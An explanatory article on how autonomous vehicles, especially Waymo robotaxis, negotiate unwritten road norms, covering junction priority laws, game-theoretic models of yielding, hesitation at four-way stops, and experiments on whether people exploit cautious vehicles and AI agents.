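# How autonomous vehicles negotiate unwritten road norms with human drivers

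## How drivers settle who goes first

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving in the conditions its makers designed it for. Human drivers settle many conflicts over road space by law, but also by custom, timing and small movements, such as easing off the accelerator or creeping out of a side road. An AV has to take part in this. If it gives way to everyone, it may make little progress at a busy junction while other drivers learn to push in front of it, but if it copies what people do, it may break the law or frighten them.

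### Two cars at a junction

Suppose two cars on perpendicular streets arrive at the same moment at a crossroads with no lights or signs. Both drivers want to go straight on, so both need the same patch of road. Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, call this a space-sharing conflict, which occurs when an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. The cars need not be on a collision course. Each driver acts on what they can see and guess of the other's intentions, so one driver may face a conflict that the other, looking the wrong way, doesn't know about. The conflict ends when somebody changes speed or direction, or when a driver learns that the cars don't need the same space after all, for instance because the other car is turning off.

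Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code requires a driver to yield (slow or stop so that another road user can go first) to any vehicle that has already entered the junction from another road. If two cars enter at once, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right, unless one of the roads ends at the junction, in which case the driver on that road yields. In Britain, by contrast, the rules in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* cover when to give way but never give anyone right of way, which is the legal priority of one road user over another at a given place and moment. Rule 146 includes a reminder that nobody has priority at some unmarked junctions.

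Drivers don't always follow such rules. For *Road Safety Differences Between Priority-Controlled Intersections and Right-Hand Priority Intersections*, De Ceunynck, Polders and colleagues observed two four-way junctions in the Belgian province of Limburg for 30 hours each. At the junction with yield signs, drivers broke the priority rule in 15 of 182 meetings between two cars, or 8%. The other junction had no signs, so the Belgian default of yielding to whoever comes from the right applied. Drivers broke that rule in 54 of 201 meetings, or 27%.

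At the unsigned junction, drivers on the busier road treated it as the main road, although the two roads were equal in law. The busy road carried about nine times as much traffic as the other. About half of its drivers held their speed as they arrived, compared with one in nine on the quiet road. Drivers on the busy road had legal priority in 86 of the meetings but went first in 124, and drivers on the quiet road mostly accepted this. At both junctions, a breach was also more likely when the driver without priority arrived first.

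At the unsigned junction, the odds of a breach were about 8.6 times as high when the driver with priority came to a full stop as when that driver merely slowed down. The breach may sometimes have caused the stop, since a driver with priority will also stop when the other car has already pulled out. The data also come from only two junctions, in dry weather and daylight. But the finding fits drivers' own reports. Björklund and Åberg (2005), in *Driver behaviour in intersections*, asked 1,276 Swedish drivers how often they would yield in ten imagined crossings where the right-hand rule always applied. The answers depended on the rule, the width of the road and what the other driver was doing. The sample fell into four groups: people who rarely yielded, people who always did, people who mostly followed the rule, and people whose answers changed from junction to junction.

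### Informal norms

A habit of this kind becomes an informal norm once drivers begin to count on it. They follow it because they expect others to follow it and to expect it of them, whether or not the law requires it. For example, drivers take turns merging when a lane closes, hold back in slow traffic to let someone out of a side road, and keep pace on a fast road when everybody is driving somewhat over the limit.

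The three norms have different legal standing. The Highway Code recommends merging in turn in very slow traffic where it is safe (rule 134), and drivers "should" leave room for cars to enter from side roads (rule 151). But they "must not" exceed the speed limit (rule 124), however many others do, so an AV that adopted all three norms would break the law by speeding.

A norm may also explain behavior that people attribute to the law. Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, points out that legal duty is a poor explanation for why British drivers keep left, because many of the same drivers ignored other traffic laws. Even people who risked heavy penalties by driving drunk usually kept left, because the danger of hitting oncoming traffic was enough reason to do so.

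Keeping right works as well as keeping left, provided everyone does it, which is one reason norms vary by place. Two towns can settle on different solutions to the same problem, and drivers in each town then do best by following the local one. According to Sugden, people first settle on the solution that stands out, and what stands out depends on their shared experience. His example, quoted by Collins in *Spontaneous order*, is a bridge on his way to work that is too narrow for two cars. Drivers who meet there for the first time have no rule for that bridge, so they borrow one from similar situations, and people who learned to drive on other roads will borrow different rules.

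A norm can be specific to a single junction. The Limburg habit of deferring to the busy road helps only drivers who know which road is busy. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes something similar on a street in Rome, where residents cross calmly through the scooters while tourists hesitate and then dash. The meaning of signals also varies. In the studies that Markkula and colleagues reviewed, drivers flashed their headlights to mean both "I am going first" and "after you". British drivers are supposed to flash only to make others aware of them. Sociologists use the term "social accidents" for the crashes that follow when people from different groups read the same situation differently, as Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*.

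### The yielding game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why a driver would yield and why being known for yielding is risky. In a simple model of the two cars at the crossroads, which leaves out the law, the norms and the road widths, each driver either goes or yields. Going while the other yields is worth 1, for the few seconds saved. Yielding is worth 0, and a crash is worth −100.

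| | Driver B yields | Driver B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A goes** | A gets 1, B gets 0 | A gets −100, B gets −100 |
| **Driver A yields** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets 1 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the dare in which two people drive at each other and the first to swerve loses. It is a standard model for junctions without signals, according to the survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025).

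Suppose driver A thinks B will yield with probability p. If A goes, A gains 1 if B yields and loses 100 if B doesn't, so the expected value of going is p − 100(1 − p) = 101p − 100. Yielding is worth 0 whatever B does, so going is better than yielding only if p is above 100/101, or about 99%.

If B resists one time in fifty, the expected value of going is 0.98 − 2, or about −1, so A should wait even though B gives way in 98% of meetings. But if B is certain to yield, going is always worth 1, and A has no reason to wait. A driver who always yields can therefore be exploited. Exploiting an AV means taking priority or space from it because one expects it to give way, when one would not have done so with a human driver.

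Human drivers have some protection from this because strangers cannot tell what kind of driver they are. A driver who meets a car at a Swedish crossroads does not know which of Björklund and Åberg's four groups the other driver belongs to, and even a small share of people who rarely yield keeps p below 99%. Robotaxis are easy to recognise, and if the whole fleet runs the same software and always yields, a driver who has learned this from one car knows it about all of them.

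These payoffs are invented, and drivers don't calculate expected values as they approach a junction, but the reasoning holds for other numbers. If the bad outcome has a payoff of −C instead of −100, going is worthwhile only when p is above C/(C + 1). Suppose resistance leads to an angry horn and some hard braking, with a payoff of −4. The threshold falls to 4/5, so B has to resist more than one time in five to deter A. A can therefore be deterred by either a tiny risk of something terrible or a larger risk of something unpleasant. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, describe the same trade-off for pedestrians, where the milder penalty is a vehicle that comes uncomfortably close. They argue that an AV that always yields teaches pedestrians to claim priority at every encounter, until the vehicle can make no progress.

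The table also shows why rules and norms are useful. If the two drivers are identical and have no rule or norm to follow, the only balanced solution is for each to yield with probability 100/101. They both stop about 98% of the time, crash about once in 10,000 meetings, and gain nothing on average. A rule such as "the car on the left yields" or "the busy road goes first" gets one of them through at once. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the rule is in a statute, as long as both drivers have the same one in mind. Problems arise when one driver follows the law and the other follows local habit.

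### Resisting while both can still stop

In the table, each driver chooses once, and they crash if both choose to go. Real drivers have several seconds and can change their minds. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models the approach to an unsigned junction as a game called sequential chicken, in which each side sees how far the other has come and chooses again at every step.

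A driver can resist early and still have room to stop. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. If the driver takes one second to react, the car needs about 46 metres to stop with moderate braking (3 metres per second squared) and about 28 metres with hard braking (7 metres per second squared). A driver who holds a steady speed 60 metres from the junction is already resisting but can still stop comfortably. At 40 metres, the driver can still stop but must brake harder. The other driver sees that the car is not slowing, concludes that p is lower than it seemed, and brakes. Most such meetings are settled before either car is in danger. Drivers say they yield more often to someone who maintains speed than to someone who slows down, as we would expect if early resistance works.

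Early resistance is safe only if the other driver notices it and interprets it correctly, and if the resisting driver is still prepared to brake. Markkula and colleagues cite crash research that found one driver's mistaken belief that the other would yield to be a key factor in fatal collisions at junctions.

Researchers call these two conditions legibility and contingent behaviour. Legibility is how easily and how early others can tell from a vehicle's movement or signals what it is about to do. Contingent behaviour is driving that responds to what the other driver has just done, rather than following a fixed policy of yielding or going. A fixed policy may be perfectly legible, but other drivers can exploit a car that always yields, and a car that never yields is dangerous whenever someone fails to look.

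Drivers compete in the same way when one of them wants to change lanes into the space in front of another. An accepted gap is the space, in metres or seconds, that a driver judges large enough to move into. A cut-in is a lane change that ends close in front of another vehicle. A vehicle's assertiveness is how readily it claims a gap or a turn that someone else also wants.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

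Robotaxis now have many of these encounters, even counting only those run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. Waymo was operating in 15 US cities in mid-November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), up from 14 at the start of September (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*). Its service areas include San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta, Las Vegas, Nashville and Tampa. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 357,000 a week, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo (2026) reports more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June.

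Freeways are the exception to this growth. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several drove into an active construction closure. Paoletto reports that the company has also temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets. For now, its cars meet human drivers mainly on city streets, where crossroads and side roads are most common.

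## Four-way stops and cars that wait too long

Many American crossroads have a stop sign on every approach, so all drivers must stop and then take turns. According to *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), an account of fieldwork by social scientists at the carmaker Nissan, cars cross in the order they arrive, and when there is a conflict, the car on the right goes first. So in a tie the driver on the left yields, as at the Californian crossroads without signs. Drivers generally follow the same procedure when traffic lights lose power.

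### Whose turn it is

The order of arrival can be hard to establish. The Nissan team asked what counts as arriving when cars stop, or keep rolling, at different distances from their lines. If one car stops just as another reaches its own line at walking pace, the first car was first to stop, but the second driver may well think it was a tie. Most drivers watch each other as they approach rather than work this out, and whoever seems likely to arrive second slows a little more. Many drivers never fully stop, although the law requires it even on an empty road.

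Drivers also go out of turn when it barely inconveniences anyone. The Nissan researchers filmed junctions with fixed cameras, interviewed people there and rode along with drivers, and they noticed a habit they called piggybacking. In their example, a red car is crossing and blocking a blue car, which is next in line. A yellow car that arrived after the blue one has a clear path, so it crosses alongside the red car. The blue car could not have gone then anyway, and other drivers accept the yellow car going first.

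Nissan's engineers were keen to program piggybacking, because their software already tracked the order of arrival and could detect whether a path was clear. They found it much harder to program behaviour that depended on how people interpret one another.

An exact definition of arrival makes the programming easier. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) includes a formal three-phase policy for all-way stops. In the first phase, the AV approaches cautiously to stop at the sign, and a variable records the exact time it stops. Recorded stop times work well for ordering cars that all stop. But software that ordered every car this way would have no place in the queue for a driver who never quite stops, whereas human drivers give that car a turn without thinking about it.

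### Google's creeping cars

In 2009, a test car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, could not get through a four-way stop. It was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward. A person would probably see that a driver inching at the line is waiting impatiently, but software that checks only whether the car's speed is zero would treat the car as still arriving. The longer the Google car waited, the more reason the other drivers had to move forward.

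The engineers made the car inch forward too. By 2011, they were showing footage of a car that yielded according to the rules at a four-way junction and, if the other drivers did not yield, moved forward a little to show that it meant to go. In *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (Johnson, 2014), Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a team that fixed problems found on test drives, said that the cars inched forward decisively when it was their turn so that other drivers wouldn't try to beat them through. If a car always yields, he said, "basically everybody will just stomp on you all day". His remark is an impression, not a measurement, but it matches the yielding game's prediction.

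Google was still adjusting this a year later. According to Fortune (2015), citing a Wall Street Journal report, the company was designing its cars to creep at stop signs and pause less often. Chris Urmson, who led the project, had called the prototypes "a little more cautious than they need to be". Human drivers had rear-ended Google's cars in 12 of their 16 minor accidents, and Fortune suggested that excessive caution might be to blame. That is possible, but 16 accidents is a very small sample, and a car that brakes for a good reason can also be rear-ended.

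Creeping forward lets a car resist drivers who try to take its turn while it still has room to stop. At 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, a car can stop within a metre even if its software takes half a second to react. Creeping may also give the car a legal advantage, since California gives priority to a vehicle that has already entered the junction.

Creeping into a four-way stop only works if the other driver notices. Barry Brown, a researcher in human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, collected 93 online videos of automated driving for an early study. Most showed Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, and nine showed Google's cars. Vice describes one of the Google videos, in which the car tried to creep into a four-way stop but moved so little that the other driver didn't realize what it was doing.

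A car can also creep forward for too long. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), users of Tesla's FSD Beta, another driver-assistance system, said the car stopped at the sign and then crept forward to check that the way was clear. This was one of the main reasons they took over at junctions. One user complained that the car would pause at a four-way stop and then creep through when it was clearly its turn, while other drivers stopped, stared and raised both hands. Another often pressed the accelerator at junctions to avoid missing the chance to go and confusing everyone else.

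Drivers creep forward to see better or to claim a turn. Other drivers have to work out which, mostly from how the car moves. A short, firm movement followed by acceleration is easy to read as a claim. If the car is still creeping when it reaches the middle of the junction, the driver seems unsure.

### The Halting Problem

Brown then studied these misunderstandings in more detail with Mathias Broth of Linköping University and Erik Vinkhuyzen of King's College London. They presented *The Halting Problem* in 2023 at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, where it won the best paper award. The study used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts had filmed from the back seat while trying out the cars, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). Inside Autonomous Vehicles identifies the vehicles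 as Waymo's and Tesla's, so some of the clips show a system that a human driver was supposed to supervise.

Brown's team used YouTube because they believed companies treat their cars' real performance on the road as a trade secret. They analysed selected sequences in depth instead of sorting all 18 hours into broad categories. This kind of analysis traces who slowed in an encounter, who saw it, what they did next, and how long each step took. It can show how a misunderstanding developed, which a count of hard braking or collisions would miss, but not how often such misunderstandings happen.

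The main difficulty was with yielding. The cars had trouble working out when to give way, and also when someone else was giving way to them. The clearest published example involves pedestrians, but the sequence is much the same as between two drivers at a stop sign:

1. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street, where there is no crossing. They want to get to the other side.
2. A driverless car approaches and slows down.
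3. The two adults wave it on.
4. The car stops right next to them and stays there for 11 seconds.
5. The family starts to cross.
6. The car starts moving as well, and they jump back onto the pavement.
7. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and apologises, explaining that it is a self-driving car.

The family had waved for the car to go first, but it did not move. After 11 seconds, they reasonably concluded that it was yielding to them. Brown argues that the car stopped to avoid hitting them, then drove at them anyway because it did not understand their signals. That fits what happened, but a video filmed from the back seat can't show what the software had detected. The software may have missed the waving, or it may have recognised the gesture and still waited because people were standing so close to the road. Engineers would fix these two faults in different ways.

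The footage described in Brown's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* also includes a four-way stop where an automated car halted because another driver was slightly slow to enter the junction. The same thing happened when a traffic cone was slightly out of place. Stopping in the road was the cars' most common response to anything unusual, which suggests that the problem at the four-way stop had little to do with the rules about turns. When the software was uncertain, it stopped the car. Brown writes that people resolve such moments with a gesture, the horn or a glance, and that driverless cars can do none of these. Software can operate a horn, but a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to gesture or glance at other drivers.

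In another misunderstanding, from Brown's earlier collection, a human driver misread the gap between two self-driving cars stopped one behind the other at a red light. People usually close up in that situation, so the driver, who was alongside, reasonably took the gap as a polite invitation to merge. The system was just keeping its normal safe distance.

These recordings show how the cars drove in early 2023 or earlier, and companies, Waymo in particular, have changed their software many times since. Brown, Vinkhuyzen and Eric Laurier followed the study with a paper on how to design a car's movements so that others can understand them. They listed five elements that a car can combine to make or accept an offer: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping.

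Brown has also filmed self-driving systems in the United States, and in March 2026 he was still describing hesitation at four-way stops. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, he says that the cars stop and wait a very long time before going. When they do move, they sometimes set off at the same time as another car and then stop again. Other drivers can't tell whether the car is going. Brown gives no counts or waiting times and does not say which companies' cars he filmed.

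His colleague Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who spent a long period riding and filming self-driving shuttle buses, points out that people in traffic have no "time-out mode". A stopped vehicle is still taking part, because everyone around it has to guess why it stopped. She thinks a vehicle should notice when people are making room for it, then accelerate quickly.

### How two cars start together

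Simultaneous starts like those Brown describes are likely when an AV decides slowly. In an example with invented times, an AV reaches a four-way stop one second before a human driver, who comes from its left, so the AV should go first even if the human sees the arrival as a tie. The AV's software waits until the other car has stood still for three seconds, and the human gives the AV three seconds to take its turn, so both cars start at about the same time.

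| Time (seconds) | AV | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops at its line | Still rolling up |
| 1 | Has the turn, but waits to be sure that the other car is staying put | Stops, and waits for the AV to go |
| 4 | Starts | Gives up waiting and starts |
| 4.5 | Detects the other car's movement and brakes | Still accelerating |
| 5 | Already stationary | Sees that the AV has moved, and brakes |
| 5.7 | Waits again | Comes to rest |
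| 8.7 | Starts | Starts |

The AV takes half a second to react and the human takes one second, so the human brakes for a car that has already stopped. Both cars then sit a little past their stop lines, and if neither changes its waiting time, they will repeat this every 4.7 seconds.

Whether they clash depends on how the AV's decision time compares with the human's patience. Let d be the time the AV takes to start after the human has stopped, and let w be the time the human is willing to wait. The human sees the AV moving one second after it starts, so the human stays put if d + 1 is less than w. The AV detects the human half a second after the human starts, so the AV stays put if d is more than w + 0.5. They both start if d lies between those limits:

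w − 1 < d < w + 0.5

When patience is three seconds, the AV therefore clashes with the human if it takes between 2 and 3.5 seconds. If it takes one second, it goes first and the human waits. If it takes six, the human goes first and they don't clash, but the AV loses its turn. At a busy junction, it could lose the next one too. A very slow AV might therefore look smoother than a moderately slow one while making less progress.

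Better sensors would not help much. The range of decision times that lead to a clash is 1.5 seconds wide, the sum of the two reaction times, and it would still be one second wide if the AV reacted instantly. Designers can't pick a delay outside the range either, because drivers' patience varies. If some drivers wait two seconds and others wait six, any delay between 1 and 6.5 seconds may clash with somebody. To keep its turn without clashing with any of them, the AV has to start within a second of the other car's stop.

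That leaves very little time to check that the other driver is waiting, which is why creeping is useful. Suppose the AV in the example starts to creep at 1.5 seconds. The human sees this at 2.5 seconds, well before giving up at 4, and stays put. Meanwhile the AV can keep checking and can still stop within a metre. Once the other driver has clearly yielded, the AV needs to accelerate rather than creep across the whole junction, as the Tesla did.

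Human drivers also break the loop in ways the example leaves out, often by waving the other car through or just going after one false start. Waving works only if the software recognises the gesture and acts on it. If the human just goes, the AV gets across eventually, but the driver may remember that it backed down.

### How common the long waits are

There seems to be no published figure for how much longer AVs wait at all-way stops than people do. The videos can't supply one because they aren't a random sample. Some come from passengers, and others from people who mounted cameras on their own cars and followed self-driving vehicles, according to Stockholm University. An owner or fan may prefer to post a drive that went well, while a strange stop will attract more viewers than ordinary ones. The researchers then chose which moments to analyse. In Brown's collection of 93 videos, the cars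 mostly behaved well.

Li, Bao and colleagues (2025) provide better data in *Interaction dataset of autonomous vehicles with traffic lights and signs*. They extracted more than 44,000 encounters between Waymo's cars and stop signs from recordings the company released. The files give the car's position, speed and acceleration every tenth of a second, along with the sign's position, so anyone can calculate how long the car stood still.

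But each clip lasts only 9.1 seconds, less than the 11 seconds for which the car stood beside the family, so the longest waits would be cut short. The extracted files also track only the AV, so researchers can't use them to tell whether a car that stood for six seconds was following the rule by letting two others take their turns or was waiting at an empty junction. For that, they would have to go back to Waymo's original clips, which include the surrounding traffic. They could then measure the shorter delays and compare them with those of human drivers at the same signs.

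## Experiments on whether people exploit cautious machines

In the yielding game, drivers who learn that an AV always waits have no reason to wait for it. Millard-Ball (2018) made this argument about pedestrians in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*. He modeled crosswalk encounters between pedestrians and cars as a game of chicken, first with a human driver and then with an AV.

In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball explains that pedestrians give way to human drivers even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere. Pedestrians know that an AV is monitoring the road and will follow the law, so they can walk out in front of it if it has enough room to brake. According to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, Millard-Ball thought this might make cities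 better for walking, but would also slow AVs down in urban traffic and could discourage people from adopting them. He had not tried it himself; he told UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* that he wanted to step in front of an AV but always saw them a bit too late.

Two of the model's assumptions apply equally to drivers: they must recognise the car as an AV and believe it will stop. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that Millard-Ball himself raised the problem of recognition. While people can't tell which cars are AVs, they may still wait to make sure a car has seen them.

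A pedestrian at a crosswalk often has legal priority, so a law-abiding AV has to stop. A driver who takes an AV's turn, however, is breaking the law and would probably be at fault in a crash. The AV gives way to that driver only because its makers designed it to avoid collisions. But a car protects its driver, so a low-speed collision would harm the driver less than it would a pedestrian. A driver could therefore need less certainty than a pedestrian that the AV will yield before trying to go first.

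### What people say they would do

In 2016, the London School of Economics and the tyre company Goodyear studied how drivers felt about sharing the road with AVs. Many were optimistic, but some expected the cars to be a nuisance and saw opportunities to bully them, according to TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017). People who can imagine taking advantage of an AV might not do it, and those who do might also take advantage of human drivers.

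Peng Liu, a psychologist at Zhejiang University, and his colleagues directly compared how willing people are to bully AVs and human drivers. For "Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?" (2020), they surveyed 495 people in China and 503 in South Korea. According to Liu's *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (2022), each participant read descriptions of 11 situations involving either an AV or a human driver. In one, a slow car was ahead of them in the middle lane of three, and they rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to overtake it on the right, where drivers are not supposed to pass. Overall, participants were more willing to bully AVs than human drivers.

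Liu's team defined bullying as improper or violent behaviour intended to damage or impede other vehicles. This definition is broader than exploitation, since someone who passes a slow AV on the wrong side may just be impatient. How much participants liked or disliked AVs in general accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their willingness to bully them.

In a follow-up study, *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, Liu, Zhai and Li (2022) examined how people judge bullying by someone else. They showed 956 people a video, filmed from inside a car, in which the vehicle ahead keeps braking suddenly. They told some viewers that the car with the camera was an AV and others that it had a human driver. When the questions named the victim, viewers rated the braking as more acceptable, less risky and less immoral if the victim was an AV. This difference disappeared when the questions mentioned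 only the braking, although viewers had received the same information about the car.

Liu also reports two further experiments in which he and a colleague described nine ordinary situations, such as following another car, and asked people how polite or impolite they would be. The answers were about the same for AVs and conventional cars. So people may be more willing to do something nasty to an AV without being any less polite to it in normal traffic. Liu cites a video survey by Ma and Zhang in which drivers with an aggressive or moderate style intended to be more aggressive towards AVs, but cautious drivers did not.

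### Games played for money

Unlike a questionnaire, an economic game requires participants to give up real money if they want to treat the other player generously. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,975 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant played one game, once, for a bonus of up to $2. The researchers truthfully told them whether the other player was a person or an AI agent. The agent cooperated as often as human players had in the same role.

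One of the games was Chicken. If both players held back, they got 70 points each. If only one held back, that player got 20 and the other got 100. If neither did, both got nothing. In the Trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second, who chose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. The Reciprocity game ended with a similar choice, after the other player had taken a risk purely out of kindness.

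| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |

The two exceptions help explain the rest. The first player in the Trust game has nobody to exploit, and participants trusted the AI agent as much as they trusted a person. In the Stag Hunt, a player who expects the partner to cooperate earns most by cooperating too, and a selfish move would leave both with less. Cooperation with the AI agent was not significantly lower in that game, so a wish to beat the machine can't explain the other results.

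Participants expected the AI agent to cooperate about as often as a human. In chicken, 67% predicted that a human partner would hold back and 70% predicted it of the AI agent, a difference that was not significant. If a player thinks the partner will hold back with probability p, going earns 100p points on average and holding back earns 70p + 20(1 − p), so going is better when p is above 40%. Most participants who predicted that their partner would hold back could therefore expect to make more money by going, whether the partner was a human or an AI agent. Yet among participants who made that prediction, 73% held back with a human partner, compared with 57% with an AI agent.

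In Millard-Ball's analysis, pedestrians take advantage of an AV because they are sure it will stop. Karpus's participants were no more confident that the AI agent would cooperate than that a person would, but they had fewer scruples about exploiting it. After the Reciprocity game, people who had exploited a cooperative AI agent reported feeling significantly less guilty than those who had exploited a human. On the road, the two motives could combine, since a driver may be more confident that an AV will yield and also feel less bad about making it yield.

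The evidence for exploitation is weakest in Chicken, the game that most resembles a junction. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game with different descriptions of the AI agent, participants still exploited it. When they repeated Chicken, more people cooperated and the exploitation was weaker. The researchers thought this was partly because participants had become more averse to risk during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the gap in the original experiment was only 13 percentage points.

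The guilt result may not hold everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American players. In the second role of the Trust game, 56% of the Japanese participants cooperated with the AI agent and 66% with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 42% cooperated with the AI agent and 41% with a human. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who had exploited the AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 among the Americans. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5.

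The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one it observed in Japan, so it doesn't show that people there never exploit machines. The evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in America is stronger, but it comes mainly from the Trust game. The result also can't be generalized to East Asia, since Liu's participants in China and South Korea said they would treat AVs worse. Karpus and colleagues suggest that, if the games are a good guide to traffic, driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York. American drivers' lack of guilt has not stopped Waymo from expanding in the United States.

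In these games, the AI agent's points benefited nobody in particular, but a robotaxi often carries a passenger, who loses time when other drivers exploit the car. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, tested an artificial agent that played on behalf of a human. In single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated with it as readily as with a person, unlike the Americans in Karpus's study. Over repeated rounds, they cooperated less with the agent, and they were more likely to exploit it when they expected it to cooperate. So having a passenger might not protect a robotaxi from drivers who meet the same fleet every day.

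People's willingness to cooperate also depends on how the machine plays. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), an experiment with 1,152 participants, agents built on large language models that played fairly drew as much cooperation as humans did, but purely cooperative agents did not. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play repeated games with a chatbot they could talk to, and cooperation was high. Cars at a junction can respond to what the other driver does, although they can't hold a conversation.

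### At the wheel

Driving adds the risk of a crash and leaves little time to think. As part of the GATEway project, TRL, formerly Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, put 60 drivers in a simulator built around a real Honda Civic. The drivers were given an information sheet explaining that AVs avoid risk and obey traffic law, and showing how to recognise the cars by their roof sensors. The AVs had a conspicuous sensor on a rack in half of the test drives that included them, and a sensor fixed directly to the roof in the other half.

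In the first task, participants waited at a give-way line and tried to cross a stream of 20 vehicles travelling at 20 mph. The gaps between vehicles grew from half a second to 6.5 seconds, so crossing became easier the longer people waited. AVs made up either 20% or 80% of the traffic, but TRL programmed every vehicle to drive the same way.

Drivers accepted an average gap of 4.62 seconds when there were few AVs and 4.42 seconds when there were many, a difference of less than 2 metres at 20 mph. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and TRL made so many comparisons that one such result could easily be chance. Participants showed no preference for pulling in front of AVs over human drivers, and they did not accept smaller gaps in front of AVs. A more conspicuous sensor did not change the gaps they accepted.

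In the second task, participants had to overtake a slow car on a dual carriageway while other vehicles approached in the next lane. They could pull out into a tight gap in front of an approaching vehicle or wait for it to pass. Participants pulled out into the gap in 21 of 120 drives when the approaching vehicle was an AV with a conspicuous sensor, in 15 of 120 when the sensor was less obvious, and in 9 of 120 when the vehicle had a human driver. This pattern would be expected if people exploit AVs they can recognise, but four drivers accounted for nearly half of these manoeuvres, and TRL considered the numbers too small for a reliable test.

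One of the four pulled out in front of the AV every time and never in front of the human driver. He said he had noticed that AVs dropped back when he did so. TRL had programmed both kinds of vehicle to slow down for him, but he could not have discovered this because he never tried it with the human-driven car.

Traffic Technology Today's *TRL study says majority of human drivers do not bully autonomous vehicles* fairly summarizes what most participants did, but it doesn't rule out exploitation by a minority. TRL's participants were also probably not the drivers most likely to exploit an AV. Their average age was 48, and they scored high on patience and care in a driving-style questionnaire. Ma and Zhang's survey suggests that such people would treat an AV like any other car.

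A Dutch field test by Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, found a clearer effect. Drivers' estimated critical gap, the smallest gap they would accept, was significantly smaller in front of a recognisable AV than in front of a human-driven car. After overtaking the AV, participants also pulled back in closer to its front bumper than they did with the human-driven car. The "AV" was a Wizard of Oz vehicle, secretly driven by a person. The participants drove real cars, but there were only 18 of them, and they drove in a controlled environment rather than in ordinary traffic.

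People may also give an AV more room. *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2022) reports a simulator experiment at T-junctions that varied how easy the AVs were to recognise and how aggressively they drove. Drivers wanted larger gaps before pulling out in front of AVs that were recognisable and aggressive. A follow-up, *Incorporating behavioral adaptation of human drivers in predicting traffic efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025), used simulator results to model streams of traffic. When the model left out the changes in drivers' behaviour, it underestimated side-road delays by up to 75%. Pushing in front of AVs should have shortened those delays, so in at least some conditions the drivers seem to have become more hesitant.

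### Why the results differ

This is partly because the questionnaires drew people's attention to the AV, while a driver at a junction has other things to look at. In Liu's video study, people judged the braking differently only when the question reminded them who the victim was. Several of TRL's participants said they had been too busy judging the gap to notice who was driving, or had recognised the AV only after it passed them. One woman looked for AVs because she thought she could pull into a smaller gap in front of them, but most participants said they based their decision on the gap and the other car's speed.

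The rewards and risks also differed. Karpus's participants earned more by being selfish, whereas TRL paid everyone £25 and put nobody under time pressure. Some of TRL's drivers said they would pull out in front of an AV if they were in a hurry. In the games, the difference between humans and AI agents was largest in the Trust game (41 points) and the Reciprocity game (21 points), where participants already knew that the other player had cooperated. It was 13 points in the two games where they had to guess what the other player would do. If this carries over to traffic, drivers should be more tempted to take advantage of an AV that has already stopped or started to slow down for them than when they have to guess whether it will.

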